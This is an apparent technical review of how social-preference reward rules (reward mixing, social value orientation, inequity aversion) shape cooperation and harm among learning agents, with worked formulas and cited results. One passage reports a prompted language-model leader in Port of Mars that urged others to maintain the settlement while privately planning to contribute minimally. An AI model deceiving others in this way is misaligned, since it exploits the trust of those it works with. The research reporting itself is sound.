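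Now suppose that players' weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and nobody knows their partner's weight. The same weights can lead everyone to cooperate or everyone to defect, depending on which they expect from others. In this example, a small rise in expected cooperation can end universal defection. If players expect 10% of others to cooperate, about 14% will find cooperating worthwhile, and expectations can keep rising until everyone cooperates.

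Hashidate also argues, less convincingly, that players who doubt their estimate of others' altruism will stop cooperating. The argument covers games in which the temptation to exploit a cooperator outweighs the fear of being exploited. Under the paper's own decision rule, a player in such a game needs less altruism to cooperate when they expect less cooperation from others, so pessimism should make cooperation easier.

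### Sharing only within a team

When agents share rewards only with teammates, an outsider's loss doesn't count in their subjective reward, just as it wouldn't for a selfish agent. But they may have more reasons than a selfish agent to cause that loss. Suppose an agent gives up 1 apple to chase an outsider away, and a teammate eats 3 more as a result. A selfish agent wouldn't do this, because it would only lose an apple. With equal sharing in a team of five, the agent gains 0.4, its share of the team's net gain of 2, however much the outsider loses.

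OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, shared rewards in this way. In the game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight each other, and each hero earns reward for things like collecting gold. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting called team spirit, *τ*, which gives each hero 1 − *τ* times its own reward plus *τ* times the team's average. A second training run, Rerun, began with a team spirit of 0.3 and raised it to 0.8. In the mixing formula, this means each hero kept 0.76 of its own reward at first and 0.36 later. OpenAI's goal was a value of 1, but it started low because heroes learn basic skills more easily from a reward that reflects their own actions.

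OpenAI also subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes, which gives each enemy's reward a weight of −0.2. When an enemy dies, it loses 1 point, and this alone adds 0.2 to the reward of every hero on the opposing team, before an adjustment for how long the game has lasted. The negative weight suits Dota 2 because only one team can win. In a game where both teams could do well, it would reward heroes for harming the other team even when their own team gained nothing else from it.

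## Social value orientation: preferences set by an angle

Reward mixing gives other agents' reward a weight of zero or more, while OpenAI Five gave its opponents' reward a negative weight. Social value orientation (SVO), a concept from social psychology, puts both kinds of weight on a single scale, an angle that expresses how much a person or agent values another's outcome relative to its own.

### The ring and the slider measure

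A person's social value orientation is the direction they would most like to move on a graph with their own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. The possible directions form a ring.

| Angle | Name | What someone at this angle tries to increase |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | Altruistic | The other's outcome |
| 45° | Prosocial | The sum of both outcomes |
| 0° | Individualistic | Their own outcome |
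| −45° | Competitive | Their own outcome minus the other's |
| −90° | Sadistic | The other's loss |

Inequity aversion has no fixed place on the ring, because someone who dislikes unequal outcomes wants to raise a poorer partner's outcome and lower a richer partner's.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced the slider measure, a test that places people on this scale. In each of six items, a person picks one way of dividing points from a range of options. In one item, they get 85 points whatever they choose, and decide whether the other person gets 15, 85 or something in between. In another, they can take 100 and leave the other 50, or accept 85 so that the other gets only 15. The score is

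SVO = arctan((mean points for the other − 50) / (mean points for oneself − 50))

A score above 57.15° counts as altruistic, 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and below −12.04° as competitive. Each cut-off lies halfway between the scores of perfectly consistent people in neighboring categories. For example, someone who always maximizes the other's points scores 61.39°, and someone who always maximizes the joint total scores at most 52.91°, so the cut-off between altruistic and prosocial is 57.15°.

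When Murphy and colleagues gave 56 people this test and two older ones, the tests on average classified about 59% as prosocial, 35% as individualistic and 3 to 4% as competitive. The most common slider score was 7.82°, the score of someone who always takes the most points but lets the other person have the full 85 when this doesn't reduce their own points. Nine extra items distinguish prosocial people who prefer equal outcomes from those who prefer the largest total. Of 79 people who chose prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to equalizing outcomes.

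Slider scores differ from ring angles and run only from −16.26° to 61.39°. A perfect competitor, whose ring angle is −45°, scores −16.26°. A sadist who cared only about the other's loss would make the same six choices, so the test can't tell the two apart. Someone with a ring angle of −15° would score −7.82° and count as individualistic, because giving up 15 points to reduce the other's payoff by 35 is worthwhile only at ring angles below about −23°.

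### Two formulas for learning agents

Researchers have turned the angle into a reward transformation in two ways. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a linear formula:

*u* = *r* · cos θ + *m* · sin θ

Here *r* is the agent's own reward, *m* is the average reward of the other agents and θ is the agent's SVO angle. The weight on the others' average is sin θ, which is negative only when the angle is negative. From 0° to 90°, the formula is the same as reward mixing except for a scale factor. In a group of five, equal sharing corresponds to about 76°, because sin θ multiplies the average reward of the other four agents. At 45°, an agent values its own reward four times as much as any one other agent's.

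A small negative angle is enough to make the fining beam attractive, since it takes 1 reward from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. With two agents, firing it increases the firing agent's utility at any angle between about −1.1° and −90°. With five agents, the fine lowers the others' average reward by only 12.5, so the threshold moves to about −4.6°.

McKee and colleagues use a different formula, in which the angle is a target for how reward should be divided:

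*u* = *r* − *w* · |θ\* − arctan(*m*/*r*)|

The agent gets its own reward minus a penalty for the distance between its target angle, θ\*, and the observed angle, arctan(*m*/*r*), where *m* is the others' average reward and *r* is the agent's own. The setting *w* controls the strength of the penalty. The observed angle is 45° when the agent earns as much as the others' average, and higher when it earns less. It is based on smoothed rewards, as in Hughes and colleagues' version of inequity aversion.

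The two formulas use the same labels but can give opposite incentives. Suppose an agent has 2 points and the only other agent has 6. The table shows how the first agent's subjective reward changes if the other agent drops to 2 points, with *w* at 0.2. It treats this as a single step and gives the target-angle result for both possible units, degrees and radians.

| Agent's angle | Linear formula | Target-angle formula, degrees | Target-angle formula, radians |
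|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | +2.8 | +5.3 | +0.09 |
| 0° | 0 | +5.3 | +0.09 |
| 45° | −2.8 | +5.3 | +0.09 |
| 90° | −4.0 | −5.3 | −0.09 |

When the other agent loses points, the prosocial agent loses subjective reward under the linear formula but gains it under the target-angle formula. It gains because the observed angle starts at 71.6°, 26.6° above the target of 45°, and the other agent's loss brings the angle to the target, which removes the whole penalty.

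Both formulas remain in use. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test games for learning agents, includes the target-angle version. Mohamed and colleagues use the linear version but add its result to the agent's own reward instead of replacing that reward, so the agent's own reward counts twice. At a nominal 45° and full strength, leaving smoothing aside, the agent gives its own reward a weight of 1.71 and the others' average 0.71, which corresponds to 22.5° in the plain linear formula. Two agents described as "prosocial" or "45°" may therefore have quite different preferences.

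### When the target-angle formula rewards harm

McKee and colleagues do not work out when their formula makes harm attractive, but it follows from the derivative. As long as all rewards are positive, raising the others' average by one point raises the observed angle at a rate of *r*/(*r*² + *m*²) radians. The weight on the others' average is therefore

- −*w* · *r*/(*r*² + *m*²) when the observed angle is above the target
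- +*w* · *r*/(*r*² + *m*²) when it is below the target

The rule gives the agent a reason to lower others' reward whenever the ratio of their average reward to its own is higher than its target angle allows. At 45°, it has a reason to hurt them whenever their average is higher than its own reward, but not once they have fallen to its level, so it behaves much like an agent with both envy and guilt. At 75°, it has a reason to hurt them only if their average is more than 3.7 times its own reward.

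When the target angle is 0°, the observed angle is above it whenever the others have any reward. An agent with this target, which McKee and colleagues call "individualistic," therefore gains from the others' losses until their average reward reaches zero, even when it is far ahead. It is also greedier than a selfish agent, because each apple it eats brings the observed angle closer to 0°. When the target is 90°, the opposite holds. With positive rewards the observed angle can't exceed 90°, so the weight on others' reward is never negative.

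The strength of this incentive depends on *w*. McKee and colleagues tried several values on populations of 20 altruistic agents, all with a target of 90°, and kept the one that gave the highest collective return, which was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. They report no separate value for agents with a target of 0°, although only a *w* of 0 would have made those agents selfish in the ordinary sense.

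The paper doesn't state the unit of the angle inside the penalty either, but radians seem more likely than degrees. Selfish agents in HarvestPatch ended up with about 0.12 apples per step each. If the angle were in degrees, an agent with a target of 0° would lose 9 points per step when it earned the same as the others, so apples would hardly matter to it. Yet populations with this target trained much like ordinary selfish agents. In radians, the loss would be about 0.16 per step, which is still more than the agent earned from apples.

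This incentive need not lead to fines. In a group of five, a 50-point fine brings the others' average closer to zero only if that average is above about 6.25. At 0.12 apples per step, an agent's smoothed reward would be about 1.2 with γλ at 0.9, or 3.9 with γλ at 0.97, so a fine would usually push the others' average far enough below zero to increase the penalty. Under the formula, agents have more reason to cause small harms, such as getting to an apple first or removing a rival for a few steps. McKee and colleagues' agents had no time-out beam, so their low use of the fining beam doesn't show that the 0° setting is harmless.

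The incentive also weakens as everyone's rewards grow, because the angle depends on the ratio of rewards. If an agent has 2 points and its rival has 6, removing 4 of the rival's points lowers the observed angle by 26.6°. If the agent has 20 and the rival has 60, removing 4 lowers it by about 1.2°.

The problem is less likely to arise when targets are high. In two populations with an average target of 75°, McKee and colleagues found that agents tended to observe angles below their targets, so the weight on others' reward would have been positive most of the time.

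### Negative rewards make the angle ambiguous

These results assume positive rewards, but fines can push rewards below zero. The ratio *m*/*r* then no longer shows who has gained and who has lost. If an agent and the others all have 3 points, the ratio is 1 and the angle is 45°. Both values stay the same if they all have −3, so a group whose members have all lost equally meets a prosocial target perfectly. An agent with 2 points among others averaging −6 has the same angle, −71.6°, as an agent with −2 among others averaging 6. When the agent's own reward is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined.

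This can reverse the incentive of an altruistic agent. Suppose an agent with a target of 90° has just been fined, so its smoothed reward is −1 while the others average 3. Its observed angle is −71.6°, which is 161.6° from the target. If the others' average falls to 1, the angle becomes −45° and the distance shrinks to 135°. The agent therefore gains from the others' loss, which a 90° target should prevent.

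McKee and colleagues' formula uses the ordinary arctangent. A version that takes the two rewards separately, usually called atan2, would fix this case. It gives angles of 108.4° before the others' loss and 135° after it, so the distance from the target grows from 18.4° to 45°. Even with atan2, the formula must measure distance the shorter way around the circle, because 179° and −179° are 2° apart. The linear formula has none of these problems, since its weights don't depend on anyone's reward.

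Observed angles can also mislead when researchers use them to describe behaviour. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) studies encounters between vehicles and pedestrians using two reward terms that are always positive, so the measured angle always lies between 0° and 90°. The paper attributes the absence of competitive angles to the task, which offers no benefit from reducing the other's reward. But a driver determined to delay a pedestrian would also score between 0° and 90°, because the angle measures how reward was divided, not what either side wanted.

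### Agents trained at a negative angle

McKee and colleagues used only target angles from 0° to 90°, because these most closely match earlier work on reward sharing. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, a follow-up on how people perceive such agents, used only 0° and 45°.

Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at a negative angle, −15°, with the linear formula. In three two-player games, agents collected "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, then met and received payoffs based on what they held. The researchers trained four agents for each game, at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and averaged the results over three training runs. Agents at higher angles collected a larger share of cooperative tokens.

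These games provide little evidence about harm that lowers an agent's own reward, because −15° is too mild to change the best response to a partner who always cooperates or always defects. In this version of Chicken, a player facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating, which gives the defector 5, while defecting leaves both with 0. An agent prefers to give up 2 points to take 5 from the other only at angles below about −22°. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent already does best to defect, so a negative angle doesn't change its best response.

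The fifth agent in their other experiment, on Externality Mushrooms, had an angle of 90°. This game gives agents a clearer way to harm others at a loss to themselves. An agent that eats an orange mushroom loses 0.1 points, freezes for 15 steps and destroys each red mushroom with a probability of 0.25. Madhushani and colleagues report that agents with "low (or negative)" angles ate mostly selfish red mushrooms and "even the spiteful mushroom".

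The negative weight may not explain this behavior, because it creates only a weak incentive for spite. At −15° in a group of five, an agent gains from eating an orange mushroom only if the others lose at least about 1.5 points in total and it loses nothing beyond the 0.1. If it would have eaten a fifth of the destroyed mushrooms itself, it never gains. The description also seems to include the agent at 0°, which has no reason to value others' losses under the linear formula. Agents may have eaten some of the orange mushrooms by mistake. Agents trained at −45° or below, where the incentive is much stronger, would provide a better test of whether negative weights produce spite.

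### Orientations given to language models by prompt

Several recent studies give language models an orientation by describing it in the prompt. The models act out what the description and the number suggest, rather than learning from either formula. A prompt for a competitive character may include a direct instruction to reduce others' outcomes.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash play Port of Mars, a game about a settlement that collapses if its five residents neglect shared infrastructure. Each player divides its time between maintaining the settlement and collecting resources for itself. Players can also use "dirty cards", which earn them points but damage the infrastructure. The five players had angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°.

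The −15° player spent about 3 blocks of time per round on maintenance and used 60% of the dirty cards available to it, while the 60° player spent 7 blocks and used 20%. The −15° player averaged 10 points and the 60° player averaged 4. The settlement still survived in 81% of games, largely because the high-angle players did much of the maintenance. In groups that included lower angles, down to −30°, the players maintained the settlement less and had more unequal scores. Their average points were often lower too, probably because a collapse left everyone with zero.

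Surprisingly, survival was higher when a low-angle player led. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that these leaders persuaded others to contribute while contributing little themselves. In one game, the −15° leader told the group that the settlement's health came first, then privately planned to allocate "a minimal amount" to it.

A competitive leader was far more damaging in the fishing game in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). Eight agents fished from a shared stock of 100 units for up to six rounds, and the stock partly or fully regrew after each round. Each leader proposed a policy for the group and also fished. Competitive leaders had angles between −12.04° and −45°, and their prompt described a competitive individual as someone who "seeks to minimize the other persons outcomes". The table shows averages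 over ten runs with a fixed leader and prompts that encouraged honesty.

| Model and leader's orientation | Rounds survived | Leader's catch per round | Group's total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prosocial | 5.8 | 4.9 | 221 |
| GPT-4o, individualistic | 3.2 | 9.1 | 165 |
| GPT-4o, competitive | 1.1 | 34.7 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prosocial | 6.0 | 5.1 | 224 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, individualistic | 5.5 | 5.4 | 222 |
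| Gemini 2.5 Flash, competitive | 1.0 | 64.5 | 100 |

With Gemini, the competitive leader took almost two-thirds of the stock in the first round, leaving about 36 units for the other seven agents. Under an individualistic leader, the others caught roughly 190 units in total. But the competitive leader also caught more than twice as much as the individualistic one over a whole game, so greed alone could explain the harm. Greed alone could also explain the dirty cards in Port of Mars. Neither game gave players an obvious way to lose points just to hurt someone else.

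When groups could elect their leader from candidates of all four types, competitive candidates often received no votes. These candidates still fished heavily even when they lost, but groups lasted much longer than under a fixed competitive leader. Faulkner and colleagues left out orientations beyond −45° because they considered them too extreme for suitable leaders. Their competitive range mixes two scales, because the −12.04° cut-off comes from the slider measure, on which nobody can score −45°.

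In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) instead gave eight language models the slider choices, scores and labels of real people. The models then played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take 75% of the pot, leaving 25% for the other. If they keep passing, the pot grows for up to six turns. In one version, passing on the last turn splits the pot equally, and in the other, both players get nothing.

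Models with higher SVO scores were generally less likely to take the pot, as were people with higher scores. Using the human profiles reduced the average error between the models' choices and the human players' choices by 25% in the version with the zero ending and 36% in the other. However, in the zero-ending version, only two of the eight models came closer to the human choices than random choices did.

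The last turn of that version is the only one where a player can clearly give up points to harm the other. Taking gives the player 180 points and the other 60, while passing gives both 0. Under the linear formula, passing makes sense only below about −72°, because the player gives up three points for every one the other loses. Models took the pot more than 80% of the time at every SVO score, but slightly less often at low scores. The difference could reflect a willingness to destroy both payoffs, but confusion is at least as likely, since three of the models had less than a 23% chance of passing a test on the rules.

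Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the slider test without assigning them an orientation. Reversing the order of the options lowered the average score, and GPT-5.4 moved from self-interested to prosocial when it predicted a participant's choice instead of choosing for itself. The models' own scores did not explain how they played the Centipede Game.

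## Unequal agents and hidden rewards: when the comparison picks the wrong target

Inequity aversion and the target-angle form of SVO both compare agents by their rewards. Researchers who use these rules to discourage over-harvesting assume that an agent with more reward has behaved worse. That is usually true of identical agents in Harvest, where an agent gets ahead by eating more apples. The assumption can fail when agents differ in ability or in how they are rewarded.

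Suppose agents A and B each eat 10 apples and leave enough for the apples to grow back, while agent C eats 16 and strips an area bare. A and C get 0.5 points per apple and B gets 1.5, so A has 5 points, B has 15 and C has 8. If A has the envy and guilt settings used earlier (α = 5, β = 0.05), its utility is −27.5. Fining C 50 points raises A's utility to about −24.7, but fining B the same amount raises it to about −7.0. A therefore has a much stronger reason to fine B, the cooperator, than to fine C, the over-harvester.

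Groups like this help to separate motives for punishment. The review *Punishment* describes these motives as hard to disentangle because cheating usually both causes the victim a loss and leaves it with less than the cheater. A cooperator with higher pay has more than the others without having caused anyone a loss.

### Harvest with two rates of pay

Demir and colleagues call a social dilemma asymmetric if, in some state, agents receive different rewards for the same combination of cooperation and defection. The game must still be a dilemma for every agent. In their main Harvest experiment, five agents got a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other five got 1.5. All ten had the 25-step time-out beam.

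Under SVO with a 45° target, this difference in reward is enough to give agents an incentive to harm. If all ten agents eat at the same rate, a low-reward agent observes an angle of about 65° and a high-reward agent about 32°. The low-reward agent then gains when the others' average falls, while the high-reward agent gains when it rises. Time-outs can lower that average without any fine, because at the decay rate Demir and colleagues used, an agent that eats nothing for 25 steps keeps only about 6% of its smoothed reward. Removing a high-reward agent lowers the average about three times as much as removing a low-reward one.

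In the experiment, high-paid and low-paid agents zapped others equally often under SVO, but the high-paid agents spent more time in time-out. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-paid agents were targeting high-paid ones. This fits the formula, but the same pattern would appear if high-paid agents mostly hit each other, perhaps because they spent more time near the apples. A count of who hit whom would distinguish the two explanations. It would also help to know whether the targets had over-harvested, because if they had, they might have deserved the hits by the game's own standard of cooperation.

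The strength of the incentive is uncertain too. The SVO penalty had a weight of 0.02. If the formula measures angles in degrees, a low-reward agent in this example loses about 0.4 points per step, nearly the value of an apple. If it uses radians, the loss is about 0.007 points.

With inequity aversion, by contrast, the low-paid agents stopped moving, and the high-paid agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for earning less than others. With their settings (α = 3, β = 0.05), a low-paid agent that eats as often as everyone else loses about 30 times as much subjective reward to envy as it gains from apples.

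However, the formula gives that agent no reason to stop. Every apple it eats adds to its reward and narrows the gap, while standing still leaves it further behind. The more likely explanation is that it failed to learn. Most of its subjective reward depends on what others eat, which may obscure the small benefit of its own apples. The high-paid agents had high sustainability but still spent a lot of time in time-out. Demir and colleagues link this to low-paid agents being absent from the area with apples, which suggests that the high-paid agents were hitting each other.

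Both rules did better than selfish learning in ordinary Harvest with the same settings, so poor tuning alone is unlikely to explain these failures. Selfish agents that got less reward per apple also zapped more than those that got more. Halving a selfish agent's reward per apple doesn't change which policy gets it the most reward, so this difference probably came from the learning process as well.

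### Unequal beams and coins

In another version of Harvest, all agents earned 1 per apple, but five had a wider beam. Selfish agents with the wide beam zapped others more effectively. Inequity aversion raised returns, peace and sustainability for the group, but it widened the differences between the two types. The comparison is less misleading here than with unequal pay, because the two types earn the same if nobody defects, so an agent that gets ahead by removing rivals has harmed them.

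Coins shows the opposite problem. In the version with unequal rewards, the low-reward player gets 0.5 per coin and the high-reward player gets 1.5. When the low-reward player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the high-reward player loses 3. When the high-reward player does the same, the low-reward player loses only 1. If both ignore colour and each collects half of the coins, both average zero. If both take only their own coins, the high-reward player gets three times as much as the other. A penalty on inequality therefore discourages cooperation, because cooperating makes their rewards unequal.

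Inequity aversion still produced some cooperation in this game, though the player with the larger rewards cooperated less. SVO barely improved on selfish learning. The unequal rewards may not be the main reason, because SVO also did worse than inequity aversion in ordinary Coins, even with the best settings Demir and colleagues found.

They also tested a version in which, after one particular player takes a coin of the other's colour, only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps. The other player can take those coins. When both players were selfish, the player with this handicap ended up with the lower return. Both were taking each other's coins, so the lower return did not indicate better behaviour. Inequity aversion and SVO both helped, but more slowly than the repaired versions described next.

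### Comparing agents within their own ranges

Demir and colleagues changed both rules in three ways. The main change is to compare each agent's smoothed reward with its own past range:

*ê* = (*e* − *e*ₘᵢₙ)/(*e*ₘₐₓ − *e*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *e* is the agent's current smoothed reward, and the other two terms are its lowest and highest values so far. The result runs from 0 to 1. In the published version, Demir and colleagues apply this normalization only to the social comparison, so agents still receive their ordinary extrinsic rewards.

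A prisoner's dilemma illustrates the idea, with rewards equal to the negative of the years spent in prison. The second prisoner has a previous conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. When both cooperate, this prisoner receives −6 on a scale from −8 to −5, which normalizes to 2/3.

| First prisoner, second prisoner | Rewards | Who is ahead | Normalized rewards | Who is ahead after normalization |
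|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1, −6 | First, by 5 | 0.67, 0.67 | Neither |
| Cooperate, defect | −3, −5 | First, by 2 | 0, 1 | Second, by 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, −8 | First, by 8 | 1, 0 | First, by 1 |
| Defect, defect | −2, −7 | First, by 5 | 0.33, 0.33 | Neither |

Without normalization, the second prisoner is behind in every row, even after defecting against a cooperator. Whatever the first prisoner does, defecting gives the second 1 more point and narrows the gap by 3, so envy raises the benefit of defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α. For the first prisoner, guilt lowers that benefit from 1 to 1 − 3β. If β is above 1/3, the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, so inequity aversion has led one prisoner to exploit the other.

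Normalization removes this perverse incentive but doesn't by itself make cooperation the better choice. Against a cooperator, defecting now changes either prisoner's utility by 1 − β, so cooperating is better only if β is above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. Against a defector, defecting raises utility by 1 + α, so mutual defection remains stable.

Agent-specific weights can make social preferences strong enough. Demir and colleagues multiply each agent's α and β, or its SVO weight, by a number they choose for that type of agent. They argue that agents with more influence over the environment should have stronger social preferences. In Coins with unequal rewards, a multiplier of 12 raised the high-reward player's β from 0.1 to 1.2. In Harvest, multipliers raised α from 3 to 12 for low-reward agents and to 18 for high-reward ones. Because the same multiplier strengthens both guilt and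 envy, an influential agent also has a stronger incentive to harm anyone who appears to be ahead.

The remaining change limits what agents know. An agent learns the normalized reward of any agent within its 11-by-11 view, and the agents in view pass on their latest information about those out of sight. Agents therefore don't need global information, but they still reveal their rewards to each other. Their information can also be outdated. If an agent was last seen at the top of a range starting at 0 and has eaten nothing since, its normalized reward falls to about 0.32 after ten steps, but the stored estimate stays at 1 until another agent sees it again. Demir and colleagues found that the average age of these estimates quickly became low in training.

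With all three changes, the low-paid agents under inequity aversion started collecting apples again, the group zapped less, and peace was higher. Under SVO, the difference in time-outs between high-paid and low-paid agents disappeared. The repaired rules also removed the differences between agents with wide and standard beams. In Coins with unequal pay, repaired inequity aversion led both players to take only their own coins, and repaired SVO produced much more cooperation than the original SVO.

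Demir and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, so we can't tell how much each one reduced harm, but their settings offer some clues. Under SVO in Harvest, the low-paid agents had a multiplier of 1, so their own weight didn't change. If they had been targeting high-paid agents, normalization is the most likely reason they stopped, though local information or the high-paid agents' stronger weights may have helped. In the wide-beam version, the two types had similar ranges of smoothed reward, so correcting for different ranges can't explain much of the improvement there, although putting all agents on a scale from 0 to 1 may have made learning easier.

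Normalization could also distort comparisons in games with fines, which these experiments did not include. Consider an agent whose smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 4 and is now 3, so its normalized reward is 0.75. A 50-point fine lowers its minimum to −47. Once its smoothed reward returns to 3, its normalized reward is 0.98. It now appears ahead of an otherwise identical agent that nobody fined, so envious agents have a new reason to fine it. A range based on what agents could achieve would avoid this, but it would be harder to estimate.

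Equalizing resources can undermine cooperation when agents differ. *Social dilemmas among unequals* analyses repeated common-project games in which players differ in endowment and productivity. Cooperation is impossible if one player has most of the money, but in some games full cooperation requires unequal endowments. Suppose the project multiplies one player's contribution by 1.8 and the other's by 1.2 before splitting the proceeds equally, and each round counts 0.4 times as much as the one before. If both players have 50, the less productive one does better by keeping its money. If the more productive player has 60 and the other has 40, the threat of losing future cooperation is enough to keep both contributing.

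### Estimating rewards that agents cannot see

In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments from October 2026, agents never receive each other's rewards. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do. It learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies that model to the others' experience to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. Mohamed and colleagues call this self-reference. The agent adds up these estimates into smoothed rewards and uses them in an ordinary social preference, such as inequity aversion. It can also include a look-ahead estimate of what each agent is about to earn.

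The three test games included Escape Room, in which agents choose at each step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. In a group of five, if at least three pull it together, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10 points. The best total is 17. Commons Harvest had a fining beam with the usual penalties of 1 and 50.

The table shows the average total reward over eight training runs, with the poorest agent's reward in parentheses. The benevolent agents give others' outcomes a positive weight without comparing outcomes between agents. Their estimates affect the policy update directly instead of changing the reward.

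| Game and group size | Selfish | Inequity aversion, true rewards | Inequity aversion, self-reference and look-ahead | Benevolent, self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, 5 | −0.3 (−0.25) | 17.0 (−1) | 17.0 (−1) | 15.7 (−1) |
| Clean Up, 5 | 248 (5) | 964 (96) | 1,353 (252) | 1,286 (83) |
| Commons Harvest, 7 | 211 (28) | −1,935 (−771) | 271 (0.3) | 416 (8.5) |

In Escape Room, the inequity-averse agents succeeded through guilt alone, because tuning had set the envy weight α to 0 and the guilt weight β to 1. The same three agents took the loss from pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then reduced the reward of any agent that had been ahead over many episodes, which doesn't give agents that are behind a reason to hurt anyone. With inequity aversion and no look-ahead, this made agents share the lever work and left the poorest agent with 1.27 points, but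 lowered the total to 13.1.

The look-ahead explains much of the improvement in Clean Up. Without it, agents with guilt see themselves as far ahead of an agent that has just cleaned the river, and may stop eating. Counting the apples the cleaner can expect removes most of this false gap. The look-ahead roughly doubled the total for self-referenced agents, which suggests that they beat the agents with true rewards because they had a better measure of who was ahead, not because others' rewards were hidden.

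In Commons Harvest, the self-referenced inequity-averse agents avoided the huge losses of those that used true rewards, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding rewards either. Tuning gave the self-referenced agents a weaker aversion to being behind, so they had less reason to fire. They also did no better than agents that rescaled their own reward and used no information about others. Those agents averaged 302 in total, and their poorest member got 31.

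### What the negative returns say about beam use

Mohamed and colleagues do not report how often agents fired the beam. They infer fights from negative returns, which only the beam can produce in Commons Harvest. The average return of −1,935 for inequity-averse agents with true rewards has a 95% interval of plus or minus 4,576. One run at about −15,500 and seven near zero would produce exactly this average and interval. If hits caused nearly all the loss in that run, there were about 300 hits per episode. In the other seven runs, the agents apparently harvested and fought little.

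Negative returns are also weak evidence of envy. With nine agents and true rewards, inequity-averse agents averaged −12,818, but benevolent agents also averaged −2,268. The benevolent agents' reward formula gives them no immediate reason to fine anyone, so something in the learning process must have contributed to their losses. It may have contributed to the inequity-averse agents' losses too.

The beam also makes others' rewards harder to estimate. Mohamed and colleagues say that its large penalty dominates what the reward model learns in Commons Harvest. The model minimizes squared error, so missing a 50-point fine counts as much as missing 2,500 apples. It also relies on image features trained for choosing actions, not recognizing rewards. As a result, it may recognize fines well but apples poorly.

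### How a wrong estimate could misdirect a fine

The following mechanism is inferred from the formulas, and Mohamed and colleagues did not test it. Suppose an agent's model overestimates another agent's reward by 0.1 per step, perhaps because it counts standing near apples as eating them. If smoothed rewards decay by a factor of 0.9 per step, this error grows to a false lead of one apple. The agent uses its true reward for itself, so no matching error cancels it. In the earlier two-agent example with α at 5 and β at 0.05, a lead of about 0.7 apples was enough to make a 50-point fine worthwhile.

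The fine would then seem to work if the model recognizes fines well, because the false lead disappears as soon as the beam hits, and training reinforces the decision to fire. If the model misses fines too, the false lead remains after firing and the agent only loses a point. A model that is good at recognizing fines and bad at recognizing apples may therefore be more dangerous than one that is bad at both.

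The closest evidence comes from experiments in which each agent saw only a 15-by-15 area. Self-referenced inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up, even though their reward estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused the failure, since the agents collected 111 apples without it, and adding it to agents with true rewards also reduced their total to zero. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the agents were reacting to "a gap that is not there". A false comparison can therefore destroy cooperation, although the reaction they describe is guilt rather than envy.

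In longer runs of Commons Harvest with the same limited view, one of the two settings for these agents collapsed into beam fights. Mohamed and colleagues did not test whether false gaps caused the fights.

Self-reference might sometimes prevent misplaced envy. In Harvest with unequal pay, an agent that gets 0.5 per apple would count a high-paid agent's apples at 0.5 too. If both ate the same number, it would see no gap and have no reason to attack. Mohamed and colleagues tested a similar pay difference in Clean Up by giving two of five agents 2 points per apple instead of 1. The poorest self-referenced inequity-averse agent earned 224, compared with 117 for the poorest agent using true rewards. But the researchers kept the settings tuned for equal pay, and agents with true rewards didn't respond to the pay difference either, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-reference protects high-paid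 cooperators from punishment.

A more direct test would give strongly envious agents the true rewards plus a known error, then record each fine and whether its target was actually ahead and had over-harvested.

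## Populations that mix selfish and prosocial agents

Most of the experiments described so far gave every agent in a group the same reward rule, although Demir and colleagues' agents differed in the rewards they received or in their equipment. Agents can also differ in how much they value each other's reward. A researcher can give a whole population one orientation, such as a target angle of 75°, or draw each agent's angle from a distribution, so that one agent gets 62° and another 84°.

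Mixing selfish and prosocial agents changes whom each agent learns with as well as what it learns from. Training shapes a policy only for the situations the agent encounters. If an agent's partners in Cleanup always clean the river, it never finds out what happens when nobody does, and it may keep waiting for apples when it later joins a group of non-cleaners. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* introduces expected action variation, which estimates how much the policies in a population differ.

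### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues compared uniform and mixed populations in HarvestPatch and Cleanup, using their target-angle formula and groups of five agents drawn from populations of 30. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°, and 80 mixed populations with average angles from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°.

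Each population covered only a narrow range of social value orientations. In a population with an average of 75°, nearly all the agents were strongly prosocial and none was close to selfish. The table gives the average collective return at the end of training, with equality in parentheses.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 (0.90) | −9.9 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 665.9 (0.97) | 1.1 (0.54) |
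| All 90° | 1,552.7 (0.29) | 563.8 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 (0.95) | 6.3 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 (0.91) | 318.5 (0.64) |
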